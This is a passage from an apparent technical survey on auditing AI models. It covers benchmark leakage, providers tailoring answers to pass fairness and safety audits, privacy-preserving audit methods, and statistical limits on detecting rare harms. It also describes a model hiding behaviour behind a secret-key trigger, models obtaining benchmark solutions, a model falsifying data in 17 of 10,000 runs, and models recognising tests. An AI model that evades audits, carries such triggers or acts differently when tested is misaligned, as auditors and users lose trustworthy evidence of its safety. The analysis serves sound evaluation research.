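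Blum and Hardt's suggested explanation is that someone who uses a test only to see whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the rules of the Ladder. Honest researchers also submit models they hope are good, whereas the attack depends on submitting hundreds of useless ones only to extract information. Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

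This is good evidence about researchers who want their models to work, but weak evidence about a provider that only wants a good score. Kaggle contestants compete for money, but they gain nothing by inflating their visible scores, because the hidden part decides the prizes. A provider that uses a published score to sell its model faces no second test. The photo contest also tested the theory only mildly. Its teams averaged about nine submissions each, and on a yes-or-no test with 3,600 visible items, even the deliberate attack would gain only about one point from that many.

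An auditor can keep this leak small by using a large test, limiting submissions and publishing only rounded totals. Companies need to take the same care with internal tests. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that a company can make its private benchmark unreliable by repeatedly using it to decide which version of a system to deploy.

### Queries that pass through the provider's interface

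Most commercial models run only on their providers' computers, so an auditor has to send the provider each query in a form its system can read. If the provider keeps copies, it can know the whole query set after the first test, without any statistical attack.

The provider still has to find the test queries among millions of others, but they are often easy to recognise. An auditor may send hundreds of difficult questions from one account within hours, all in the same format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, publishes the standard instructions it places before each problem. This helps other researchers interpret and repeat the tests, but it would also let a provider find the private problems by searching its records for those instructions. There is no evidence that any provider has done this. A contract can forbid it, but an auditor who sees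 only answers cannot check whether the provider complied.

The provider receives the queries without their answers, but it can pay experts to solve them, as with a public test, or have a stronger model solve them with more time than the test allowed. The query set is then effectively public for the provider's next model, even though nobody else has seen it.

Limiting submissions does not help, since one full test is enough for the provider to copy every query. The Ladder and the reusable holdout do not help either, because they control the information in the scores and assume that the provider learns about the queries in no other way. If the auditor draws fresh queries after each model is final, the provider's copies of the old queries are harmless, except as examples of what the auditor tends to ask.

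### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

An unpublished test set can still be available to an AI developer, as FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a collection of original, unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, and OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions of all but 50. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them.

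According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI received many of the FrontierMath problems and solutions before it announced o3. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on them. OpenAI staff denied using the data at all to guide the development of o3. Both statements may be true, but nobody outside OpenAI could verify them from the score. A promise not to train on the problems also does not, by itself, rule out using them to choose between versions of a model.

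Epoch's first remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, though it would receive the problem statements. Epoch was still finishing the set when it published its explanation. Withholding the solutions makes tailoring more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a company that can commission 300 research-level problems can also pay mathematicians to solve 50.

Epoch went further with Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems, two of which are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the other 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch keeps both the statements and the solutions of the remaining 20. Results on the two groups can therefore be compared directly. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and five of the eight were among the 20 held-back problems.

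| Tier 4 problems | Number | Solved by GPT-5 Pro at least once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has statements and solutions | 28 | 3 (11%) |
| Epoch holds back both | 20 | 5 (25%) |

If OpenAI had tailored the model to the problems it owned, we would expect the opposite pattern. But the model solved too few problems for the comparison to detect a small advantage. If eight solutions were scattered at random over the 48 problems, five or more would fall in the held-back group about 18% of the time, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. The two groups may also differ in difficulty.

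Running the test weakened the separation. Epoch entered the problems into the companies' web applications because GPT-5 Pro and two competing models, from Google and xAI, were not yet available through a programming interface. This sent the text of the 20 held-back problems to OpenAI's computers. The results in the table are unaffected because GPT-5 Pro already existed, but a later model's results on the same 20 problems would be weaker evidence.

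Secrecy also limits who can find mistakes in a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of these. Outsiders can look for faults in a public benchmark, though serious ones can still remain for years, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.

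Withholding solutions from a provider also doesn't help if its models can get them another way. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had obtained benchmark solutions from Hugging Face's systems.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If secrecy protects a benchmark, we might expect private benchmarks to stay useful longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* by looking at saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. They had reason to expect a difference, because earlier work they cite by Balloccu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

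They collected 60 text benchmarks, 56 public and 4 private, mostly from the reports that large developers publish with their models. For each one, they took the scores of the five best models and divided the gap between first and fifth place by an estimate of its standard error. If R is the result, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models have the same score, and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

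Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between public and private benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that hiding the test data does not prevent it. Age and size mattered more. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated.

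Four private benchmarks are too few to support a firm conclusion about secrecy. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would be about 7% to 93%, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. It also compares benchmarks at one point in time, so it does not directly measure how fast any of them became saturated.

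The count of 29 depends heavily on how one estimates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. This treats MATH-500 as if it had 22 questions. With all 500, its saturation index would drop from 0.92 ("very high") to about 0.14 ("low"). When they checked this choice, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% remained in the same category.

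Saturation is a poor measure of tailoring. Akhtar and colleagues stress that models may all score near the top because they have mastered the task. Scores can also cluster well below the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to limit contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%.

Tailoring by a single provider can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models all score 80% on a test of 500 questions, so the saturation index is 1. If one provider stores enough answers to reach 95%, the index falls to about 0.09. The benchmark now appears better at separating the best models, but the difference comes from the stored answers. Comparing saturation rates therefore cannot settle whether secrecy prevents tailoring, even with a much larger sample.

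A saturated test can still be useful for certification, because an auditor needs only the rate of the model being certified, even if competing models have the same score.

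## Can a test be run without the provider knowing which queries count?

A provider has to receive a query in some form before it can answer. The auditor can still hide the correct answers, which responses it reads, who is asking, or the text of the query. Each of these makes it harder for the provider to tailor its responses to the test, but requires the auditor to trust somebody.

### Secret labels

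Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a provider can always appear both fair and honest if it knows which models the auditor would believe. They therefore give the auditor a secret set of cases with known correct answers from independent sources. For a service that removes harmful posts, these could be posts that people have already judged. The provider sees the posts when the auditor submits them, but not the judgements.

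The auditor measures the disparity between groups and counts how often the answers contradict the secret labels. If this error rate reaches a threshold τ, the auditor concludes that the provider has altered its answers. An unfair provider has to change some answers to look fair, and those changes may introduce mistakes.

Since the provider cannot see the labels, its best strategy is to change as few of its answers as possible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance that the auditor will detect these changes. They treat each possible list of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space, with the secret labels at the centre of a ball of radius τ. The auditor would believe any model inside the ball. The fair models lie on a flat surface at a distance δ from the centre. The provider moves its model to the nearest point on this surface, and the auditor catches it if that point is outside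 the ball.

The chance of detection depends only on the number of queries, n, and the ratio δ/τ. If the secret labels are perfectly fair, δ is 0 and the auditor never catches the provider, because moving the model towards fairness also moves it closer to the labels. If δ equals τ, the auditor always catches the provider. For a ratio of 0.1, the calculated chance is about 20% with 100 queries and 98% with 1,000. With two groups of equal size, this ratio corresponds to labels with a disparity of 9 points and a limit of 20% wrong answers.

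These figures assume that an honest model always stays within the threshold and that the provider's model is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The second assumption greatly favours the auditor, because in 1,000 dimensions over 99.99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 1% of its radius. The theorem therefore describes providers whose models already barely pass as honest, so almost any change would expose them.

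A real provider may have more room to manipulate its answers. Suppose its honest answers are wrong 15% of the time and the error threshold is 20%. It can then alter almost 5% of its answers even if every change introduces a mistake. If the groups are equal in size, this reduces the disparity between them by almost 10 percentage points. If some changes correct mistakes, the provider can hide an even larger disparity.

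Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a provider could cheat to a similar extent in their experiments. They trained models to predict employment from US census data and to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. To simulate cheating, they applied four standard methods for making models fairer only to the answers the auditor would see. The provider could hide disparities of 10 to 20 points between groups, and almost all the methods could hide the model's original disparity completely.

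A larger audit solved the problem in only one of four cases. The researchers set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. For smiling, a photo attribute that is easy to recognise, the disparity a provider could hide fell towards zero. For another photo attribute and both types of employment model, a provider could still hide some disparity even in the largest audits. The threshold was strict, since an honest provider whose model was slightly worse than the best one would have failed.

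An auditor using this method has to trust its labels and be confident that the provider cannot reproduce them. The second condition is more plausible for facts about people, such as whether someone had a job, than for benchmark questions, which a provider can pay experts to answer.

### Reading the answers in secret

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an "oblivious" audit, which hides the auditor's choice of queries:

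1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers.
3. The auditor reads a random selection, for example 400 answers, and the provider does not learn which.

The last step uses private information retrieval. For each answer it wants, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 at the position of that answer and a 0 everywhere else. The encryption lets the provider do arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them. The provider multiplies its table of answers by the list and returns the result, which only the auditor can decrypt. Everything multiplied by 0 disappears, leaving the chosen answer. Because the provider processes the whole table, it learns nothing about the choice, and a check against the commitment prevents it from altering the table. With a table of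 128 KiB, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval takes around a millisecond.

Secret reading does not by itself reveal a false answer. For that, the auditor needs verification queries, which are candidates for which it already knows what the provider's model really answers. Suppose the provider has changed m of n answers, the auditor has planted k verification queries, and each has a probability q of going unrecognised by the provider. The auditor then finds at least one changed answer with probability

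1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

In the earlier example of a balanced 400-query audit, a provider can hide a disparity 0.01 above the accepted limit by changing two answers. With five verification queries and q = 0.8, the auditor catches the provider with probability 1 − (1 − 0.8 · 2/400)⁵, or about 2%.

In the oblivious audit, the provider does not know which 400 of the 2,000 candidates the auditor will read, and a random selection may show a larger disparity than the whole set. To be safe, the provider has to bring the disparity over all the candidates well below the limit. By Theorem 1 of the paper, it passes with probability at least 1 − r if it makes

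m = ⌈ ( |d| − ε + √( 2 ln(4/r) / n_min ) ) · N_min ⌉

changes. Here d is the true disparity over the candidate set and ε is the limit. The smaller group has N_min members in the candidate set and n_min in the auditor's selection. For a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 220 changes, and the same five verification queries would expose the provider about 37% of the time.

Theorem 1 shows how many changes are enough, but not that the provider needs that many, so the increase from 2% to 37% doesn't hold for every provider. A provider content with a roughly even chance of passing can reduce the disparity over the candidate set just to the limit. This takes 10 changes in 2,000, the same share as 2 in 400, so the auditor again catches the provider only about 2% of the time.

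Even a provider that wants a 95% chance needs far fewer than 220 changes. The usual normal approximation for random samples gives about 84, which the auditor would detect about 16% of the time. The figure of 220 also makes sense only if the auditor accepts a disparity of at least 0.21. With a stricter limit, the provider would remove the entire disparity before making 220 changes.

The oblivious audit does make cheating less reliable. In the ordinary audit, the provider can guarantee a pass by changing two answers. In the oblivious audit, it must either accept a substantial risk of failing or change a larger share of its answers. Adding candidate queries increases the number of answers it must change but hardly affects their share, and detection depends on that share. Selecting more of the candidates to count reduces random variation, so the provider needs a smaller safety margin and the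 advantage over an ordinary audit shrinks.

Godinot and colleagues tested their method on data about credit card defaults, criminal reoffending (the COMPAS data set) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). They trained a model on each data set and calculated what a provider would have to do to hide half of its disparity with an 80% chance of passing. The audit covered half of the candidate set. The table shows three of the seven combinations of data and groups they considered, with 50 verification queries each.

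| Data and groups | True disparity | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit detects cheating up to about twice as often as the ordinary audit, but this follows from how Godinot and colleagues set up the comparison. The accepted disparities were so small that no number of changes would let the provider meet the condition in Theorem 1. For such cases, they assume that the provider removes its whole disparity, and the counts in all seven combinations match this assumption. They therefore compare a provider that hides half of its disparity in the ordinary audit with one that hides all of it in the oblivious audit.

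A provider would not need to go that far. For COMPAS by race, the normal approximation gives about 94 changes for an 80% chance of passing, instead of 156. The auditor would then detect the cheating about 75% of the time, only modestly better than 68%. In the hate-speech example, detection is poor with either method because the disparity is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates.

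The verification queries are also hard to obtain. The formula treats every mismatch as manipulation, so the auditor has to know the model's real answers, which may differ from the correct ones. The credit models were about 82% accurate, so if the auditor checked five verification queries against the correct labels, an honest provider would produce at least one mismatch in about 63% of audits.

Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor could collect the model's own answers through the provider's public interface. But the provider knows the candidate set, so it can give its altered answers to anyone who submits one of the candidates. The public answers then match the audited ones, so the auditor can't detect the manipulation by comparing them. The provider can continue to treat everyone outside the candidate set unfairly.

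The candidate set is in effect a public query set. An oblivious audit can support a claim about the 2,000 candidates, but to extend that claim to other people, the auditor has to trust the provider not to treat the candidates specially. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that if the candidates are not representative, passing may not mean better behaviour elsewhere. The same problem would remain with a perfectly representative set if the provider stored the answers for it.

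More verification queries would improve detection, but catching two changes in 400 with 95% probability would take about 750 of them, more than the audit contains. An auditor with that many genuine answers from another source could use them to measure the disparity directly.

### Asking as an ordinary user

An auditor can get genuine answers by sending queries through ordinary accounts, so that the provider treats it like any other customer. The auditor does not have to trust the provider, but it must be confident that the provider cannot recognise the queries.

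A single auditor may struggle to produce enough realistic queries. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose sharing the work among organisations such as hospitals, employers and civil-society groups. Each sends queries based on its own records, then tells the others how many queries it sent about each of two groups and how many in each group received a positive decision. The combined counts give the overall disparity, and no organisation has to share its private records with the others.

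The organisations then have to trust one another's numbers. Biswas and colleagues simulated an audit of a language model that labelled online comments as toxic, and compared comments about Christians with comments about Muslims. The true disparity was −0.23. With 20 honest participants, two others who reported invented numbers were enough to make the model look fair.

To guard against false reports, the participants report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries per round, and give less weight to anyone whose new reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In experiments with two language models, this prevented very unfair and moderately unfair models from passing as fair even when 49% of the participants were dishonest, although the dishonest participants did not cooperate with one another. The consistency check alone would miss someone who reported the same false rates from the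 beginning, but the limit on queries per round restricts that person's influence.

Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider cannot distinguish audit queries from ordinary traffic. This assumption is plausible for realistic job applications sent by many employers, but less so for the questions in a typical benchmark. An auditor can spread its queries over many accounts and several weeks, but it cannot easily estimate the chance that the provider still recognises them, so it cannot state the error probability that a certificate requires.

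Covert queries also lose their value after use, because the provider can train on them. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) advises researchers to withhold secret test data from a provider until the provider offers a way to exclude it from training. A covert auditor can use an exclusion open to every customer, but requesting a special one would reveal that it is an auditor.

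### Testing inside sealed hardware

Secure hardware, described earlier as a way to prove which model produced a score, can also hide the queries. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from a reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the engineering consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before.

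The setup was meant to keep the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. The model ran on the prompts inside an enclave, a sealed area of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a fingerprint of the software inside it. Both sides are meant to check this fingerprint and approve the code before they send in anything secret. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and judged them.

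This only works if the software inside the enclave cannot send the prompts out. A provider may want to keep some of its code secret, so Trask and colleagues propose restricting the secret parts to an approved list of operations that cannot access the network. They could not do this fully in the pilot because replacing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering work. Some code was therefore neither inspected nor restricted, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running.

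According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud operator and the provider under test. AVERI therefore had to trust Google in several ways, although the enclave was meant to reduce the need for that trust. The prompts were probably still safer than in an ordinary test, where Google would have received them as plain text.

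The machine's location also matters, because someone with physical access can defeat current secure hardware and forge its reports, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail*. The chip makers say their protection does not cover such attacks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that users have to trust the chip maker and also trust the cloud operator to guard the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that well-guarded data centres are more resistant. But guards don't keep out the company that owns the machines, so an audit would be more convincing in a data centre that the provider does not control.

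An auditor could also repeat the test on hardware from several makers, as *Attestable Audits* suggests. Anyone who doubted one maker could then rely on the results from another. But every additional machine holds a copy of the secret queries, and a single compromised one could leak them.

Running tests on sealed hardware used to be expensive. The *Attestable Audits* prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell graphics processors, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now the main bottleneck. They still have to extend their method from a single graphics processor to the clusters that the biggest models need.

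To stop a provider from switching models after the test, *Attestable Audits* also proposes running the public service in sealed hardware, which checks that the model's fingerprint matches the audited model's.

### Computing on encrypted queries

Encryption can hide the queries without special hardware. With fully homomorphic encryption, a provider can run its whole model on a query it cannot read and return an answer that only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor no longer has to trust a chip maker or a cloud operator to keep the queries secret.

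The difficulty is speed. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system that needs just under 100 seconds on a graphics processor to produce one token with Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model. At 100 seconds per token, 1,000 replies of 100 tokens each would take 116 days, not counting the time to process the questions. 1,000 multiple-choice answers of one token each would take a little over a day. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a system 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, but the longer test would still take about two months.

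Existing systems also require the auditor's computer to take part after every token, as Kanpak and Unat (2026) explain in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. Their own system leaves all the work to the provider's computer, but it takes 544 seconds per token with the smallest version of GPT-2, after more than an hour processing the prompt.

Godinot and colleagues chose private information retrieval largely because it takes less computation than running a neural network on an encrypted query. Running the network takes at least one large encrypted multiplication per layer, whereas retrieving a stored answer takes only one in total. With retrieval, however, the provider knows the candidate set.

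Encrypted queries do not guarantee honest answers either. Yu and colleagues assume that both sides follow the agreed procedure, although each may try to learn the other's secrets. A dishonest provider could run a more cautious model on every encrypted query. As long as encrypted answers take minutes per token, few people other than auditors are likely to request them, so the encryption itself would reveal the audit. To rule out a switch of models, the auditor would also need proof that the provider used the model it had committed to, which would require even more computation.

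### Publishing tests that are hard to learn from

Other methods make the test public but try to keep it out of training data. Jacovi and colleagues recommend putting the questions in an encrypted file and publishing the password next to it. Web crawlers then collect only unreadable text, while any researcher can open the file. A licence forbids distributing unencrypted copies.

Jacovi and colleagues say the method is for developers who sincerely want clean test data. It can prevent accidents like the one with Soofi S, as long as nobody posts a readable copy. But it doesn't stop a provider that wants to cheat, since the password is public, so the auditor has to trust the provider almost as much as with an ordinary public benchmark.

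A test's author can instead publish the questions and replace each answer with its hash, the kind of short fingerprint used in commitments. Anyone can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the answer. The answers have to be short and unambiguous, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. Multiple-choice questions don't work because a cheat can hash all the options to find the one that matches.

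Deliberately slow hash functions make guessing take more computation. At one hash per minute, a processor core would need about a week to try 10,000 answers. But a provider can pay experts to solve the questions, then use the hashes to check which of their answers are right. This method protects the answers only from people who cannot work them out, so it is more useful for keeping dangerous knowledge private than for preventing tailoring.

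*LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it converts the text into a large set of internal numbers and uses them to generate its reply. Training normally requires the text itself, because the model learns by predicting each token. The test's publisher would therefore release only the internal numbers, computed by a widely used "anchor" model. Compressed, the numbers for all of MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes.

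Models represent text differently internally, so each one would need a translation from the anchor model's numbers to its own. The auditor would have to trust that this translation did not make a model look better or worse than it is, and that nobody could reconstruct the questions. The second assumption is far from certain, because a model that can answer a question from the stored numbers may also be able to repeat it on request. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest several defences, including adding noise to the numbers and keeping the anchor model's weights secret.

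Even if all of this worked and the provider never learned the questions, it could still cheat. The published files contain the correct answers as plain text so that anyone can score a model. The provider could recognise each set of numbers and return the answer stored beside it.

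## What do secret, fresh queries still leave uncertified?

If an auditor keeps its queries secret, draws them only after the provider has committed to a model, and never reuses them, the provider can't tailor the model to those queries. But the audit can still miss harms. Some are too rare to appear in the sample, and others depend on circumstances that are common in use but rare in tests.

### Harms too rare to appear

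The sampling bound from the first section gives a margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 queries, which is far too wide for a harm that must stay below one in a thousand. If a test finds no harmful answers at all, a more direct calculation gives a tighter limit. When a model answers a share p of queries harmfully, the chance that n independent queries all come back clean is

(1 − p)^n

A model with a harm rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of passing all 299 queries, so a clean result rules out a harm rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to rarer harms.

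| True harm rate | Clean queries needed for the 5% level | Chance that 520 queries all come back clean | Chance that 100,000 queries all come back clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 36.8% |

A model that receives a million relevant requests a day would still give ten harmful answers a day at a harm rate of one in 100,000. Ruling out such a rate would take 299,572 queries, or about 25,000 hours of expert work at five minutes per query. Kaur treats 100,000 queries as the feasible maximum for any benchmark, and concludes that auditors need other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

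That ceiling depends on an assumed budget, and automation can raise it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from the company's staff. One language model imitated the tools and another judged the results. The judge gave none of Astra's runs its most serious rating. If the tasks were independent and the judge missed nothing, this would limit the rate of behaviour that serious to about one in 18,000, with 95% confidence. If the judge missed half of the cases, the limit would be about one in 9,000, so an auditor who replaces experts with software has to know how often the software misses a harm.

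The same system card gives a real example of a rare failure. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 299 runs would have found no falsified data about 60% of the time.

Auditors can also look for tests that separate acceptable from dangerous models more sharply. Suppose experts spend a week trying to extract dangerous help from a model, and such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 clean queries to get equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely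 with an acceptable model. The auditor therefore has to estimate both success rates by trying the campaign on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. The auditor must also count the whole campaign as one trial, however many questions the experts ask, because each question depends on the answers to earlier ones.

### A clean result against a single failure

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to compare the evidence from a clean result with the evidence from one harmful answer. The comparison is between a model with harm rate p and a safer one with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result on n queries favours the safer model by a factor of

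((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n

The next table shows the results for 520 queries, the size of AdvBench, the public collection of harmful requests described earlier.

| Harm rates compared | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the more harmful model |
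| 0.0005% and 0.001% | 1.003 to 1 for the safer model | 2 to 1 for the more harmful model |

Kaur concludes that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur is right about the size of the two ratios, but both favour the safer model. A model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 queries, so even one is fewer than expected. Kaur's conclusion does not mean that a clean test could cancel out a failure found elsewhere.

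At harm rates below about 0.27%, a single harmful answer is evidence for the more harmful model, and below 0.13% it is stronger evidence than a clean result. A reproducible failure also proves that the model is capable of the harm, while no number of clean answers can prove that it isn't.

### Are AdvBench's 520 prompts enough?

Kaur states that AdvBench is large enough to certify a harm rate of 1%, since 520 is more than 299. This holds only if the prompts are independent draws, but many of AdvBench's are near-duplicates, as noted earlier. Kaur's own discussion of related prompts shows how easily the margin can disappear. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by

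1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family of related requests and ρ is the correlation between a model's answers within a family. With a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones if each family has 10 members, and about 153 if each has 25. Both numbers are below 299.

Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation, and here it is too pessimistic. The more exact method Kaur recommends, a beta-binomial model, gives a 2.6% chance that a model with a 1% harm rate passes in the first case and a 7.6% chance in the second, so only the second misses the 5% standard. But if the correlation were 0.5, the chance would be 22% even with families of 10. Kaur did not measure the correlation for AdvBench.

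No such correction can account for AdvBench being public. If a provider has trained its model to refuse these 520 requests, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 13.7. Even without such training, a model's refusals may depend on alarming words in the requests, as the rewording study found. Kaur lists generalisation beyond the tested prompts as a separate requirement and recommends that independent bodies keep secret collections. The figure of 299 is therefore a minimum for secret, independent queries, and AdvBench's prompts are neither secret nor independent.

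### Behaviour that depends on a feature

An auditor learns little even from secret queries if they come from the wrong population. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble genuine attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

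A harm that is common in use can be almost absent from a test if it depends on some feature of the input. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Let e be the probability that a test query has the feature, and d the probability that a query in use has it. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. L is the gap between the model's average loss on inputs with the feature and its average loss on inputs without it. An auditor who draws m random test queries and estimates the average loss in use will, in the worst case, have an expected error of at least

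(dL/4)(1 − e)^m

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only on inputs with the feature. Their average losses in use differ by at least dL. With probability (1 − e)^m, none of the test queries has the feature, so both models give the same answers and the auditor has to report the same estimate for both. Averaged over the two models, that estimate is off by at least dL/2. (Srivastava's proof takes a looser step, which is why the formula divides by 4.)

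Suppose the feature appears in one test query in 10,000 but in one real query in five. The model is harmless on queries without the feature and harmful on half of those with it, so L is 0.5 and the harm rate in use is 10%. A test of 1,000 queries misses the feature about 90% of the time, and the formula gives a minimum expected error of 2.3 percentage points.

With 30,000 queries, the chance of missing the feature falls to 5% and the minimum error to about 0.1 points. But these figures assume that the auditor already knows what the two possible models are like. A real auditor would see perhaps one or two harmful answers in 30,000, a rate of about 0.005%. To get from that rate to 10%, the auditor would have to work out what the harmful cases have in common and how often it occurs in use.

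If the feature never occurs in the test, e is 0 and a larger sample doesn't help. For example, no number of 20-minute laboratory tests would have revealed the Fiat 500X's delayed cut in pollution control, described earlier.

Srivastava also considers an adaptive auditor, who can choose any query and use each answer to plan the next. This auditor gains little if a secret, random-looking rule scatters the model's bad behaviour over the possible inputs, because earlier answers give no clue about where to look. But the guaranteed error is much smaller in this case, because the proof makes the bad inputs as rare in use as in the test.

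A third result uses cryptography to make the bad inputs common in use but practically impossible for an auditor to find. The model misbehaves only if the input contains a valid code, which nobody can produce without a secret key. A provider's app could add such a code to every customer's request. An auditor working without the app could then send any feasible number of queries and still be unable to distinguish the model from a safe one. The result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the auditor being unable to run the function that checks the codes. It would also fail for an auditor who used the app as an ordinary customer.

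All three results are about the worst case. Srivastava constructs models that hide their behaviour perfectly whenever the feature is absent, and states that the results do not imply that ordinary trained models do this. The results also assume that the auditor has no access to queries from real use. If the auditor in the example could sample those queries, one in five would have the feature and a test of 1,000 would reveal the problem. But before a release the model has no users, so the auditor has to rely on queries to earlier models.

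White-box access adds less than Srivastava's summary suggests. It lets the auditor use a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the feature is present. If the auditor knows how often the probe is wrong, it can use real queries to estimate how common the feature is in use, without judging any answers. Srivastava also claims that the auditor can estimate the whole average loss. For an accuracy of 5 points at 95% confidence, with a probe that is right 90% of the time, the formula requires about 62,000 real queries and as many test queries. But in the earlier example, only about six of those test queries would have the feature, too few to measure how harmful the model is when the feature is present. The proof wrongly treats all 62,000 as available for that measurement. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor who has real queries and can judge the answers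 needs only about 740 of them for the same accuracy, and no probe.

### Recognising a benchmark and recognising a test

A model's behaviour could also depend on whether it takes a query to be part of a test. Fresh queries prevent it from recognising a particular benchmark, but it may still infer from the situation that someone is testing it.

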